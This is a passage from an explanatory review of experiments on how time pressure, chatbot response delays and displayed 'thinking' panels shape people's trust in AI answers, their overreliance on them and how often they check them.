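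|---|---|---|---|
| First: no time limit | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 points |
| Second: no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 points |
| Second: 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 points |
| Third: no pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 points |
| Third: pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 points |

### What the 30-second limit changed

The time limit made people worse at the problems. In the second experiment, the chatbot was unavailable on one randomly chosen problem. Accuracy without the chatbot was 46.9% with no time limit and 32.6% with one. On the problems where people could use the chatbot, accuracy fell from 51.9% to 38.9%.

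However, the limit didn't increase overreliance. People followed 72.3% of wrong answers under time pressure and 74.6% without it. They also opened the chatbot no more often when rushed, on 49.9% of problems compared with 53.9% for people with unlimited time. Both figures should have risen if time pressure mainly made people defer to a machine.

Discrimination fell from 5.7 points to −4.9, so rushed people followed wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. The drop could be due to chance, since the test of whether time pressure affected people's use of right and wrong advice differently gave a p-value of 0.102. But the result is also compatible with a sizeable loss of discrimination, so it doesn't prove that time pressure makes no difference.

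Timeouts further complicate the comparison. Shaw and Nave scored a problem as incorrect if the participant ran out of time. If they also counted timeouts as failures to follow the chatbot, some of the drop in following right answers (from 80.3% to 67.4%) came from people who ran out of time rather than rejected good advice. In that case, timeouts would also have lowered the rate for wrong answers, and people who answered in time may have followed wrong advice more than 72.3% of the time.

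An analysis of all three experiments together suggests that they do. It covers cases in which people opened the chatbot and got a wrong answer. Under time pressure, people rejected that answer and found the right one in 6.2% of cases, about 12 percentage points fewer than without pressure. They rejected it but still got the problem wrong in 13.8%, about 8 points more. By subtraction, they followed the chatbot in 80% of cases under pressure and about 76% otherwise. The odds of following the wrong answer rather than rejecting it and finding the right one were 3.19 times as high under pressure, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.03 to 9.88, so the effect could be anything from negligible to very large.

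The time limit thus seems to have done harm mostly by leaving people unable to find a better answer, with at most a modest rise in how often they accepted the chatbot's. This matters for measuring harm because rejecting a wrong answer is enough to be right in a yes-or-no task, while an open-ended task also requires time to come up with the right answer.

Following an AI can also be a sensible response to a deadline. Under time pressure, participants who opened the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of problems when it was set to be right and 12.1% when it was set to be wrong. Rushed people without the chatbot solved 32.6%. By these figures, regular users would do better than people without the chatbot if it was right more than about 35% of the time. With unlimited time, that threshold rises to about 44%, because people without the chatbot solved more problems when they weren't rushed. Both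 thresholds are rough, since participants chose how much to use the chatbot and frequent users may have differed in ability. But the chatbot in the experiment was right only about half the time, and current models would solve nearly all such problems. A rushed person who follows a good model will usually do better than one who doesn't, except on the few occasions when the model is wrong.

The effect of a deadline also depends on the kind of help the AI gives. In 2024, Swaroop and colleagues gave people logic puzzles with several forms of AI assistance, with and without time pressure. Time pressure changed how people used each form, so the most useful form under time pressure was not necessarily the most useful without it. People who tended to overrely on the AI also used the forms differently from people who didn't. Shaw and Nave's participants had to open a chat window and type a question,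 which took up part of their 30 seconds. If the answer had already been on the screen, the rushed group might well have followed it more often.

### A reason to use the time

Unlimited time alone did little to make Shaw and Nave's participants critical. In the conditions with no deadline, pay or feedback, they followed between 74.6% and 80.0% of the wrong answers. They could all have reworked the problem, but most presumably saw no need.

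In the third experiment, some people received 20 cents and an entry into a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each problem whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of the right answers, so the gap between how often they followed right and wrong answers rose from 7.6 to 34.5 percentage points. General distrust can't produce this improvement, because it would lead people to reject more right answers too. Neither group had a deadline, so the difference came from how people used their time.

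The experiment combined pay with feedback, and the two could affect people differently. Pay gives people a reason to make an effort. People learn from feedback that the chatbot makes mistakes and that the obvious answer to this sort of problem tends to be wrong. Knowing to distrust the obvious answer would help them even without an AI, and accuracy rose from 42.4% to 64.2% on the problem where the chatbot was unavailable. Part of the gain in discrimination may therefore come from people getting better at trick problems in general. Few chatbot users get similar feedback, since they may never find out that an answer about a tax rule or a historical date was wrong.

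People also differed a lot in how often they followed wrong answers. In the first experiment, those who said they trusted AI more followed more of the chatbot's wrong answers, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer. Only the link with trust appeared again in the second experiment. Even when pay and feedback gave people a reason to think, they followed 57.7% of the wrong answers.

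In Meyer and colleagues' research on hard-to-read type, many people likewise solved some of the trick problems only after a hint. They apparently needed a sign that they should recheck their first answers.

These experiments suggest that people need time to check some answers carefully, but that having time is rarely enough to make them do it. They can't work through a multi-step problem in a few seconds, however motivated they are. Even with plenty of time, they often accept a plausible answer unless a question, a reward or an earlier mistake gives them a reason to doubt it. Bago, Rand and Pennycook's results are the best evidence that time helps without any reward, though their participants had already been asked to judge accuracy.

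### A deadline is not a fast machine

These experiments limited people's time to think or interrupted them, but none varied how quickly an AI replied.

Under a fixed deadline, a faster chatbot leaves people more time to judge its answer. Suppose someone has 30 seconds to solve a problem and spends 15 of them reading it and typing a question. They have 14 seconds to read and judge the answer if the chatbot replies in one second, but only five if it takes ten. They could work on the problem themselves during the longer wait, but they would have much less time to compare their solution with the chatbot's. Adding a delay without relaxing the deadline could therefore make it harder for a doctor with patients waiting, or a moderator with a quota, to check answers.

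Fast AI tools can still put people under time pressure indirectly. An employer who buys a tool that drafts a report in seconds may expect staff to approve more reports per hour. The time pressure experiments would then apply to those staff, but the pressure would come from the quota, and slowing the tool by a few seconds would not remove that pressure.

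## Do people read a machine's delay as care or as weakness?

Even without a deadline, people may judge an answer partly by how long it took. If a mechanic spends an hour under a car, the customer might think the mechanic is thorough or can't find the fault. Experiments with slow algorithms and chatbots have produced both reactions.

### Judging quality by effort

People rely on the effort heuristic most when quality is hard to judge directly. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) describes a 2004 study in which Kruger and colleagues asked people to compare two paintings by the same artist. Some read that the first had taken 18 hours and the second four, while others read the reverse. Both groups preferred the painting that had supposedly taken longer. The 2020 paper also cites a limit to this preference,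 found by Kupor and colleagues in 2014. People thought more highly of a difficult decision when someone had put a lot of thought into it, but generally thought less of an easy decision made the same way.

Software usually hides its work, so users see little effort to reward. *The Labor Illusion* (Buell and Norton, 2011) tested the effect of making a website's work visible. In the study, 266 people looked up the same trip on a mock travel site. Everyone got the same flights, some at once and others after a wait of 10 to 60 seconds. Half of those who waited saw only a progress bar, and the other half also saw a running list of the airline sites the service was searching and the fares it was finding.

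People who watched the search rated the service's value at 5.36 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.96 for people who saw only the bar (d ≈ 0.47). The value score combined ratings of quality, wanting to use the service, willingness to pay, and whether other people would approve of it. Scores tended to fall as the wait got longer, with or without the display.

In a second experiment, 118 people each used an instant site and a slow one, then chose between them. When the slow site showed its work, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a minute. When it showed only a progress bar, 42% preferred it after 30 seconds and 23% after a minute. Buell and Norton write in the abstract of *The Labor Illusion* that people can prefer websites with longer waits, but in this experiment a majority did so only when the site showed its work.

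In a third experiment, people rated the service 4.76 when results came at once but 3.82 after watching a progress bar for 30 seconds. Those who watched the running display for 30 seconds rated it 5.13. Another group first saw a list of about 100 sites the service would search, then waited with only the bar, and rated it 4.49. Explaining the work in advance therefore made up about half of the difference between the bar and the display.

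Seeing the work seems to affect people more than how much work is done. The group that saw the list in advance valued the service less than the group that watched the search, even though they believed it had searched more sites (53 on average, against 28). In a fourth experiment, searching 36 sites instead of three did not significantly change the ratings, although people who could see the search rated the larger one higher (5.16 against 4.65). Buell and Norton think that visible effort makes people grateful, which leads them to rate the service more highly. Customers can be grateful without believing that the fares are more accurate, so gratitude could raise satisfaction with an AI system without making its answers more believable.

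### Slow forecasts from algorithms and from people

Efendić and colleagues tested beliefs about accuracy more directly, in seven studies with 1,928 people. In the first three, participants imagined working in university admissions or sales and having to consult either a colleague or an algorithm called StatCast before making a forecast. They read that the colleague's or algorithm's forecast had come quickly ("immediately", for example) or slowly ("after a long pause"), but they didn't have to wait for it themselves.

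The table shows how slowness affected their ratings. The figures are a version of Cohen's d for within-person comparisons, and a negative number means the slow forecast did worse.

| Forecast | Accuracy, algorithm | Accuracy, colleague | Willingness to use, algorithm | Willingness to use, colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student success (304 people) | −0.11 | 0.25 | −0.11 | 0.37 |
| Product sales (302 people) | −0.14 | 0.15 | −0.17 | 0.21 |
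| Product sales, with questions about effort (486 people) | −0.14 | 0.85 | not reported | not reported |

People thought slow forecasts were less accurate than fast ones when they came from an algorithm, but more accurate when they came from a colleague. The penalty for slow algorithms was small. In the third study, people rated the accuracy of a slow algorithm 4.69 out of 7 and a fast one 4.91, while they rated a slow colleague 4.85 and a fast one 3.34. The question in that study reminded people of the speed before asking about accuracy, which may have exaggerated the gap for colleagues.

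Efendić and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to how hard people think forecasting is for humans and for algorithms. In the third study, 81% of people called it difficult for a human and 79% called it easy for an algorithm. People thought slower forecasts took more effort from either source, but they saw effort as a sign of accuracy only when the forecast came from a colleague. This explains why people don't rate an algorithm higher for being slow, but not why they rate it lower. Efendić and colleagues speculate that people might take slowness as a sign of bugs, but they did not test this.

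Two experiments with 100 people each tested whether task difficulty matters. Participants read that a forecast was easy because nine or ten useful pieces of information were available, or very difficult because there were only one or two. When the task was difficult, slow forecasts seemed more accurate to them than fast ones. When it was easy, slow forecasts seemed less accurate in one experiment and no different in the other. But slowness had no significant overall effect on the ratings of algorithms in either experiment. In a supplementary study, people rated an algorithm of average expertise as more accurate when it was slow. The tendency to rate slow algorithms as less accurate is therefore easy to remove and sometimes reverses.

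The later studies used real forecasts of English football matches. In one, 236 people each rated 12 forecasts from an algorithm that was always fast or always slow. The fast forecasts averaged 4.68 for quality and the slow ones 4.06, an effect size (d) of about 0.42. The gap was 0.44 points on the first forecast and 0.78 on the last.

In the final study, 200 people saw 12 forecasts, each with a response time of 0.9 to 2.9 seconds (fast) or 10.9 to 12.9 seconds (slow). They each picked three forecasts and earned five pence for each that came true. Of the 600 picks, 63.5% were fast forecasts, although the experimenters assigned the speeds at random. The figure was 67.6% among Americans and 59.3% among Britons, who knew the league better.

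These picks measure reliance, which the accuracy ratings do not. But when someone who knows nothing about Blackburn Rovers has to choose between forecasts, even a small preference for fast ones can decide the choice. People who care about the outcome, or who can judge the answer for themselves, might pay much less attention to speed.

Another of the studies suggests that people are less willing to rely on an algorithm when its forecasts are slow, but no more willing when they are fast. Participants rated how likely they were to disregard the algorithm and consult a colleague. The average was 3.90 for slow forecasts, 3.48 for fast ones, and 3.54 in a separate group of 50 people who learned nothing about timing. If chatbots work the same way, people would not trust an answer more because it was instant.

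### A chatbot that waits 2, 9 or 20 seconds

Tan and colleagues recruited American adults who used AI assistants at least once a month and had each complete three tasks with the GPT-4o chatbot. Each participant actually waited through the same delay on all three tasks, either 2, 9 or 20 seconds, with a pulsing cursor as the only sign of activity. About half did creative tasks, such as writing a slogan or the missing middle of an article. The others did advice tasks, such as reviewing a decision about a job offer or improving a reply to a friend who wanted to become an artist.

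Afterwards, participants rated the answers from 1 to 7 on seven qualities. Thoughtfulness averaged 5.76 in the 2-second group, 6.09 in the 9-second group and 6.11 in the 20-second group. The 2-second group's average was significantly lower than each of the others (d was roughly 0.3 for both). Usefulness ratings differed significantly only between the 2-second group (6.19) and the 9-second group (6.44). Ratings for clarity, relevance, understanding of the task, trustworthiness and whether the answers met expectations did not differ significantly between groups.

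The result for usefulness is less secure than the result for thoughtfulness. A standard correction for testing seven ratings requires a p-value below about 0.007. The overall effect of latency on thoughtfulness had a p-value of 0.007, right at that threshold, and the effect on usefulness had a p-value of 0.028, above it.

Average trustworthiness ratings ranged from 5.80 to 6.19 across the groups. The experiment was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect on trust, but it could easily have missed one as small as the penalty for slow algorithms that Efendić and colleagues found.

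Latency made no detectable difference to how people used the chatbot. Whatever the wait, they submitted between five and six prompts on average over the three tasks, with more for creative tasks (6.20) than for advice (5.14). Only 5.4% edited a prompt, and 6.7% asked the chatbot to redo an answer. About 90% copied some of its text, and 46% pasted text into the final answer box. The tasks had no single right answer, so Tan and colleagues couldn't measure overreliance or discrimination, and they didn't record whether people checked anything elsewhere.

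Many people paid little attention to the wait. In the study by Tan and colleagues, 27% of participants reported noticing a delay at 2 seconds, 66% at 9 seconds and 82% at 20 seconds. When asked how the delay affected them, 45% of the 140 people who had noticed one described little or no effect, and 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Another 14% suspected a technical problem, mostly after the longest waits, and one person in the 20-second group wondered whether the internet had cut out. Only five people, all in the 9-second group, described using the time productively, for example to reread the instructions or plan the next question.

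A weakness of Tan and colleagues' study is that they excluded 63 people whose typical wait was more than 20% longer than intended. The cutoff was therefore 2.4 seconds for the fastest group and 24 seconds for the slowest, so an extra half-second could exclude someone only from the fastest group. If the exclusions removed different kinds of people from each group, such as those with poor connections, the groups were no longer strictly random.

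Press coverage has made the findings sound stronger than they are. NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better*, an article from the engineering school where Tan works, warns that people may place undue trust in slower systems. That is possible, but the experiment did not find that delay raised trust. The article also quotes Tan saying that a short pause can make "the same response" feel more thoughtful. However, people in different groups were not rating identical texts, because GPT-4o wrote a new answer for each prompt.

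People using the same model may still get different answers, because a delay can change what they ask. Twelve participants described adapting to the wait, seven of them in the 20-second group. One put as much information as possible into each prompt, because a follow-up would mean waiting again. More detailed prompts may get more thoughtful answers, so the higher ratings may partly reflect better text. The published comparison covers the number of prompts people sent, but not how detailed they were. Showing everyone the same answer after different waits would rule out this explanation.

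### The same text, all at once or piece by piece

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared identical texts in *Worth the Wait?*, though they studied delivery rate instead of latency. They used data from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors ask two anonymous chatbots a question and vote for the better answer. To save money, the site sometimes reused a stored answer when a model had already answered the same question. A random draw decided whether a visitor got a stored answer or a new one.

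New answers appeared piece by piece as the model wrote them, and took a median of 4.3 seconds to finish. The site's programmers had meant stored answers to appear gradually too, but a flaw in the code cut the pauses short, so the median stored answer finished in 0.3 seconds. The two answers started to appear at the same time, but one side might fill up immediately while the other was still growing.

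Visitors preferred answers that appeared gradually. In votes between a stored answer, which appeared at once, and a new one, which appeared gradually, the stored answer won 22% of the votes that produced a winner. Chen and colleagues also found 265 texts that had been in such votes both as stored answers and as new ones. The same text won 57% of its votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Visitors could attach labels to their votes, and when a text appeared at once, they were 23 percentage points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial, and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect.

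This conflicts with the idea that instant answers feel easier to process and therefore truer. The compar:IA designers had themselves expected that visitors might perceive faster responses as more fluent or reliable. But the labels were optional and came with the vote, so some visitors may have been justifying a preference they already had instead of reporting a belief about accuracy.

Part of the penalty came from the contrast with a chatbot that was visibly still writing. But even when both answers appeared all at once, each received fewer thumbs-up reactions than answers in conversations where both appeared gradually. Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. Text that appears gradually may look like work, as in Buell and Norton's experiments, or it may be easier to follow than a sudden block. They cite a 2025 experiment by Zhou and colleagues that favors the second. People rated the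 quality of AI-written text slightly higher when it appeared a little faster than reading speed, and they found that pace the most comfortable to read. To help separate the explanations, researchers could tell some readers that software sets the pace regardless of how much computation the answer took. This should weaken the effect only if people were crediting effort.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether visitors preferred slower answers. Heavy demand on a model's provider slowed its answers on some days, so they could compare faster and slower answers of similar length from the same model. In 80,205 votes, they found no evidence that visitors favored the slower ones. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of doubling an answer's total time ran from a 5.4 percentage point drop in its chance of winning to a 1.4 point rise. Busy servers lengthened the total time to the last word, whereas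 Tan and colleagues delayed only the first word and kept the delivery rate fixed, so people might still take a pause before an answer as a sign of thought even if they don't see slow writing that way.

### Explained waits and visible reasoning

Tan and colleagues left their waits unexplained to study the effect of time alone, but many commercial chatbots show a status message or a summary of the model's reasoning. Tan and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which a message such as "Analyzing your request..." during a pause made a system seem more transparent and trustworthy. Buell and Norton similarly found that a list of sites made a 30-second wait more acceptable, though a list contains much more information than such a message.

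*Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) tested longer statements of a chatbot's supposed thoughts. Its 234 participants were asked to tell a chatbot based on GPT-4o about a habit they wanted to change and a recent upsetting situation. One group saw only the chatbot's suggestions. Two other groups first saw a panel that showed the chatbot "thinking" for five seconds, in words that emphasized either expertise or emotional support. GPT-4o wrote the panel's text from a separate instruction, so the text was closer to a performance than to a record of how the model reached its answer. The instruction for the suggestions was identical in all groups.

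The group that saw expert-sounding thoughts averaged 71.6 on a 100-point scale of understanding and trust, significantly higher than the 61.7 average of the group that saw no thoughts. The group that saw emotionally supportive thoughts averaged 65.4, which was not significantly higher than the average of the group that saw none. Only one of the scale's four questions asked about trust, and the others asked whether the chatbot understood the person's goals, needs and intentions. Ratings of the chatbot's competence didn't differ significantly.

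The thinking panel also added a five-second wait, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the words from that of the delay. But both kinds of thinking took the same five seconds, and only one clearly raised the score for understanding and trust, so the words probably mattered more than the time. Several participants mentioned the pause itself. One thought the chatbot had taken time to answer "mindfully", while another found it irritatingly slow.

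Visible reasoning can change decisions as well as ratings. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) describes an experiment in which people made decisions with an AI's advice. In the first phase, they agreed with the AI 88.7% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 90.0% with brief reasoning and 90.7% with extensive reasoning. In the second phase, they had crucial information that the AI lacked, and the experimenters told them so. Agreement fell to 77.3% without reasoning, but only to 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning.

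These figures measure reliance, although the title refers to trust. The reasoning increased reliance by one or two percentage points when people knew no more than the AI, and by about four when they had their own information to add. A display that helped people judge when to defer should have increased the difference in reliance between the phases, but this one reduced it. Cox and colleagues report that He and colleagues found something similar for loan decisions. When an AI gave explanations in conversation, people felt they understood it better and trusted it more, but they also overrelied on it more.

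More reasoning did not produce more agreement. Similarly, searching more sites did not significantly raise the value of Buell and Norton's travel service, and Tan and colleagues' chatbot seemed no more thoughtful after 20 seconds than after 9. People may look for some sign of work and pay little attention to how much there is. If so, a designer could get most of the effect from a short message, whether or not the model has done the work it implies, so the honesty of such displays is important for anyone who wants to slow AI down on purpose.

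### Why the results conflict

In 2023, researchers in Germany reported a laboratory experiment in which 116 students could earn money by making good use of advice from an AI. Some tasks called for quick intuition and others for careful thought. On both kinds of task, students were less averse to the AI's advice when it took longer to respond. Efendić and colleagues found the opposite, even though both experiments paid people according to the outcome.

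| Evidence | What was slower | Ratings | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efendić and colleagues | Stated time to make a forecast | Slow algorithms slightly less accurate | Fewer picks for slow forecasts |
| Experiment with 116 students | AI advice | – | Less aversion to slow advice |
| Tan and colleagues | First word of a chatbot's answer | Slow answers more thoughtful, equally trustworthy | No detectable change |
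| Chen and colleagues | Whole answer, because of busy servers | Slightly more thumbs-down | No detectable gain or loss in votes |

Efendić and colleagues suggest that people reward slowness on tasks they think are hard for a machine, which could reconcile some of these results. Advice about a friend's career may seem harder for a computer than a sales forecast, so people may think a chatbot should take its time over it. But Tan and colleagues didn't ask how hard their participants thought the tasks were for the chatbot, and the effect of latency on ratings didn't differ significantly between creative and advice tasks. The German students were also less averse to slow advice on both kinds of task, though with only 116 of them, the study could have missed a moderate difference between the tasks. Believed difficulty probably matters, since directly changing it changed how people rated forecasts,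 but it doesn't explain all of these results.

People may also compare a wait with the speed they expect. Tan and colleagues cite research by Riemer and colleagues suggesting that once people are used to a system, unexpectedly fast or slow responses can reduce their confidence. Quick text models now start answering in about two seconds, so nine seconds is slow by comparison.

Yet the people in Tan and colleagues' experiment used AI assistants regularly, and they gave the speed closest to normal their lowest ratings for thoughtfulness. Expectations also don't explain why the penalty for slow football forecasts grew over 12 rounds. If people had adjusted to a slow algorithm, the penalty should have shrunk. Expectations do help explain why, after 20 seconds, some people stopped thinking the chatbot was taking care and suspected a fault.

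The same delay can affect people differently because their expectations depend on experience. Chen and colleagues describe a 2022 laboratory experiment by Gnewuch and colleagues, in which a delayed chatbot reply had opposing effects on how much people felt they were dealing with a social being and on whether they intended to use the chatbot. The effects also differed between new and experienced chatbot users, so an average across both groups could hide real effects in each. Since far more people have used a chatbot now than in 2022, results from novices may no longer describe the typical user.

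The form of the exchange could matter too. People may treat a chatbot as a conversation partner, whose pause can suggest thought, and a forecasting program as a calculator, whose pause just seems slow. The 43 people who thought Tan and colleagues' chatbot was thinking fit this explanation. But even between people, a slow reply isn't always a good sign, as listeners' reactions to pauses in speech show. Chen and colleagues cite research by Hart and colleagues in which faster replies made people more likely to be hired by signaling responsiveness.

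Speed can affect whether people think they are talking to a person or a chatbot. In a field experiment by Zhang and Narayandas, also described by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot had just failed to understand customers. When a human agent using AI then replied unusually quickly, the customers took the speed as a sign that they were still talking to a chatbot, and their mood worsened. Nobody seems to have tested the conversational explanation directly by giving people the same advice after the same delay, once in a chat and once as the output of a calculation.

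Whether a study measures ratings or behavior doesn't determine whether it finds that slowness helps or hurts. Tan and colleagues found that delay affected ratings but not behavior. In Efendić and colleagues' experiments, speed affected both in the same direction. Speed had the opposite effect on the German students' use of advice. The choice of rating matters more, because people can find an answer more thoughtful without trusting it more.

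Efendić and colleagues also told people about delays instead of making them wait. A delay is hard to miss in a written description, whereas a fifth of the people who waited 20 seconds for Tan and colleagues' chatbot didn't report one. Some of the descriptions, such as "with a substantial lag" and "after an extensive delay", also imply that the forecast should have come sooner, which could make an ordinary wait seem like evidence of a fault. This wording can't be the whole explanation, because people also preferred fast football forecasts when they saw only a number of seconds.

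People could still use those numbers to compare speeds, since each person saw the same algorithm take about two seconds for some matches and about 12 for others. A program that is usually quick and sometimes slow may seem to be struggling. Tan and colleagues' participants saw only one latency, so they couldn't compare it with faster answers from the same chatbot. In Efendić and colleagues' studies with mixed speeds, a slow algorithm scored no lower than a fast one on the first forecast each person saw. In the study where everyone saw only one speed, slow forecasts scored lower from the start, but that was also the study that used words such as "lag". People are probably most suspicious of a delay when something draws their attention to it and a faster response seems normal, and most generous when a chatbot simply pauses before it writes.

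## Do people search, re-ask and check less when a system is fast?

Asking another question takes longer on a slow system, which could lead people to scrutinize answers either less or more. Miller expected people to leave many inquiries unmade when systems were slow, and those could include questions that test an earlier answer. But a badly chosen question also wastes more time on a slow system, so people may think more before they ask.

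A few seconds of latency could determine whether a user checks an answer. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that a user thinks there is a 5% chance that checking will catch a mistake that would waste ten minutes of their time. The check is then worth up to 30 seconds. If it requires three follow-up questions, each needing eight seconds to type and read, it takes 27 seconds with a latency of one second and 54 seconds with a latency of ten, so the user would check only with the faster system. Latency matters much less for a check that involves five minutes of reading, because a few more seconds barely change the total time.

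### Fewer commands and more planning

Shneiderman's review *Response Time and Display Rate in Human Performance with Computers* (1984) describes an early experiment in which Grossberg and colleagues gave four experienced users a series of computational problems, with average delays of 1, 4, 16 or 64 seconds. At 64 seconds, the users entered substantially fewer commands and paused longer between them, but solved the problems in about the same time. They had apparently replaced some trial and error with thought.

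Larger experiments showed the same tendency. Bergman and colleagues had 105 students work out a hidden rule by testing patterns. Students who got instant feedback needed 10.61 trials on average, while those who waited about ten seconds needed between 9.19 and 9.47. Liu and Heer's *The Effects of Interactive Latency on Exploratory Visual Analysis* (2014) describes O'Hara and Payne's work on sliding-tile puzzles. When people had to type a command to move a tile instead of pressing a key, they planned more in their heads and solved the puzzle in fewer moves.

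Weinberg found that the better speed depended on the task. In a computerized chemistry lesson, 120 students worked with delays of 0.33 or 1.25 seconds. On questions where a wrong guess brought a hint, students made an average of 11.11 errors with the short delay and 4.73 with the longer one. But when they had to keep a simulated distillation within set limits, they broke the limits 28.40 times with the short delay and 35.04 times with the longer one, because the longer delay meant they could correct the process less often.

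In all these tasks, the computer reliably showed people the result of each attempt, so guessing quickly did little harm. A chatbot gives no such signal when it is wrong, so a user who asks five quick questions may get five plausible answers and not know which to believe. Quick trial and error is therefore probably less useful with a chatbot than it was for Weinberg's students.

### Errors at 4, 12 and 24 seconds

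Barber and Lucas (1983) studied 100 clerks who assigned telephone equipment to customers' service requests. Each request took at least ten exchanges with a computer, which normally responded in about six seconds. For four days, they raised the average to 14 seconds on 29 terminals. The table uses the figures in Shneiderman's review.

| Response time | Requests processed | With errors | Error rate | Without errors |
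|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 287 | 49 | 17% | 238 |
| 12 seconds | 222 | 16 | 7% | 206 |
| 24 seconds | 151 | 70 | 46% | 81 |

Shneiderman's explanation is that clerks made hasty decisions when the computer was fast, and lost track of what they were doing when it was very slow. This fits Miller's view that waiting in the middle of a task strains short-term memory.

The clerks still completed the most error-free requests at 4 seconds, and they preferred shorter waits. Going from 4 seconds to 12 led to 33 fewer errors but also 32 fewer correct requests, so the slower pace was better only if an error did more harm than a correctly processed request did good. An error in a drug order could easily do that much harm, while one in routine paperwork might not.

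The 12-second optimum doesn't hold for all tasks. In two studies of simple data entry at Bell Laboratories, error rates stayed about the same with delays from 2 to 45 seconds. According to Shneiderman, Barber and Lucas changed only the average delay, so the slowest responses may have come at busy times or on difficult requests. They also measured the clerks' own errors, and a delay that makes people more careful in their own work won't necessarily help them notice a machine's mistakes.

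### Typing without looking at the screen

Teal and Rudnicky argued in 1992 that people change how they work to suit the computer's delay. They had people copy three-digit numbers from a printed list into a computer, which paused after each number before accepting the next. *How Machine Delays Change User Strategies* (O'Donnell and Draper, 1996) describes three methods that Teal and Rudnicky identified. With delays of up to about 0.6 seconds, people typed as fast as they could without looking at the screen for the prompt. Between 0.6 and 2.25 seconds, they estimated when the computer would be ready and started typing then. Above 2.25 seconds, they watched the screen and waited for the prompt.

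In the experiment, people looked at the machine's output least when it was fastest. Looking for a prompt is far simpler than judging whether an answer is true, but the result shows that people can stop checking without being told to, once checking starts to slow them down.

O'Donnell and Draper repeated Teal and Rudnicky's experiment with 12 people and partly reproduced its results. They found signs of people estimating the delay and watching for the prompt, but no clear sign of people typing without pausing or looking. They suspect this was largely because people got tired and stopped to rest or glance at the screen. Their program also made people correct each wrong number before continuing, which the original did not, and people made fewer premature keystrokes when mistakes had greater consequences. O'Donnell and Draper also think people probably watch the screen more closely for a few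 entries after making an error. People's habits therefore seem to depend on recent mistakes as well as on speed.

### An extra half-second per action

Planning works well when people know what they are looking for, but in open-ended exploration they often don't. Liu and Heer studied this kind of exploration by asking 16 people with data analysis experience to explore two datasets through linked charts. One dataset had 4.5 million check-ins from a location-sharing app, and the other had 140 million records of US flights. Each person used the normal system for one dataset and a version that added 500 milliseconds to each action for the other. They had up to 30 minutes per dataset and described their thoughts aloud.

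The extra delay led people to do less brushing (moving the mouse over part of one chart to highlight the matching data in the others) and to see less of each dataset. They also made fewer observations, generalizations and hypotheses per minute, although they didn't stop any earlier. The drop was mainly in findings that combined several charts. Liu and Heer detected no significant change in findings based on a single chart.

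People who began with the slow version made observations and generalizations at a lower rate even after they switched to the normal one. Of the 16 participants, six hadn't noticed a difference in speed, and 15 said the delay hadn't influenced them. Asking chatbot users whether latency affects their checking would therefore probably reveal little.

These results may not carry over directly to chatbots. Brushing normally took 20 milliseconds, so the half-second delay made it 26 times as slow. Zooming went from 1 second to 1.5, and people didn't zoom significantly less often. An extra half-second on a chatbot that already takes two seconds is more like the change in zooming. The delayed system also skipped some updates when people moved the mouse quickly, so they had less to see. Liu and Heer counted findings without requiring anyone to verify them, so a higher count could include more mistakes.

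The experiment still helps explain why delay did so little harm to Grossberg's users. They had a definite problem to solve and could plan a few good commands, whereas people exploring a dataset can't plan a search for a pattern they don't suspect. Checking an AI's answer can resemble either task. A user who doubts a particular date can test it with one well-chosen question, even on a slow system, but a user with no specific doubt will find an error only by exploring, and is more likely to give up if each step takes longer.

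### Slower web searches

*Speed Matters for Google Web Search* (Brutlag, 2009) describes experiments in which Google delayed search results for some users and compared their daily number of searches with that of a control group. According to Liu and Heer, a 300-millisecond delay reduced the number of searches, and the reduction lasted for days after normal speed returned. Brutlag treats the number of searches as a sign of satisfaction, but it doesn't measure how much people check answers, because the lost searches could have been attempts to check a medical claim or idle questions about a film.

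Laboratory experiments have produced less consistent results. Maxwell and Azzopardi (2014), in *Stuck in traffic*, gave 48 students search tasks and varied whether search results, documents or both were slow to load. Economic theory predicts that when searches take longer, people will open more documents per search to get more out of each one. The students didn't do this when only the results were slow, but they did when the total time per search, including composing the search, was longer. Slow documents alone didn't make them read for longer, but slow results and documents together did.

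The time students spent on each search, not counting the delay, was strongly correlated with how many searches they made and how many documents they examined. Typing a question to a chatbot often takes longer than waiting for a fast model to start answering, so suggested follow-up questions could do more than a faster model to encourage re-asking.

People can also adapt to short delays without making worse decisions. In *Search costs and adaptive consumers*, Sonntag delayed product information in a laboratory experiment and found no effect on the quality of people's choices. Tan and colleagues found no detectable difference in the number of prompts people sent a chatbot between waits of 2 and 20 seconds. Delay seems to have the most consistent effects when people perform many quick actions in a row, which they seldom do in chatbot conversations.

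### One answer instead of a page of links

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people in spring 2023 to choose one SUV from each of five pairs for a delivery business, based on the ratio of cargo space to length. Some people used a conventional search engine that returned links, and others used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The last pair included a Toyota 4Runner, for which the model often gave the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down.

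| | Search engine | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Average number of queries | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct on the four routine choices | 92% | 95% |
| Correct on the choice where the model often erred | 93% | 47% |

People with the language model worked twice as fast and did equally well on the routine choices, but they did much worse on the last pair. Of the 51 people who used the model, 30 asked it only one question about that pair. It gave 23 of them a wrong answer, and all 23 made the wrong choice. Nobody who received a wrong answer asked about the same measurement again, although the answer listed an oddly small cargo space for a large SUV. People rated the two tools as equally reliable, so those who received a wrong answer apparently didn't notice the error.

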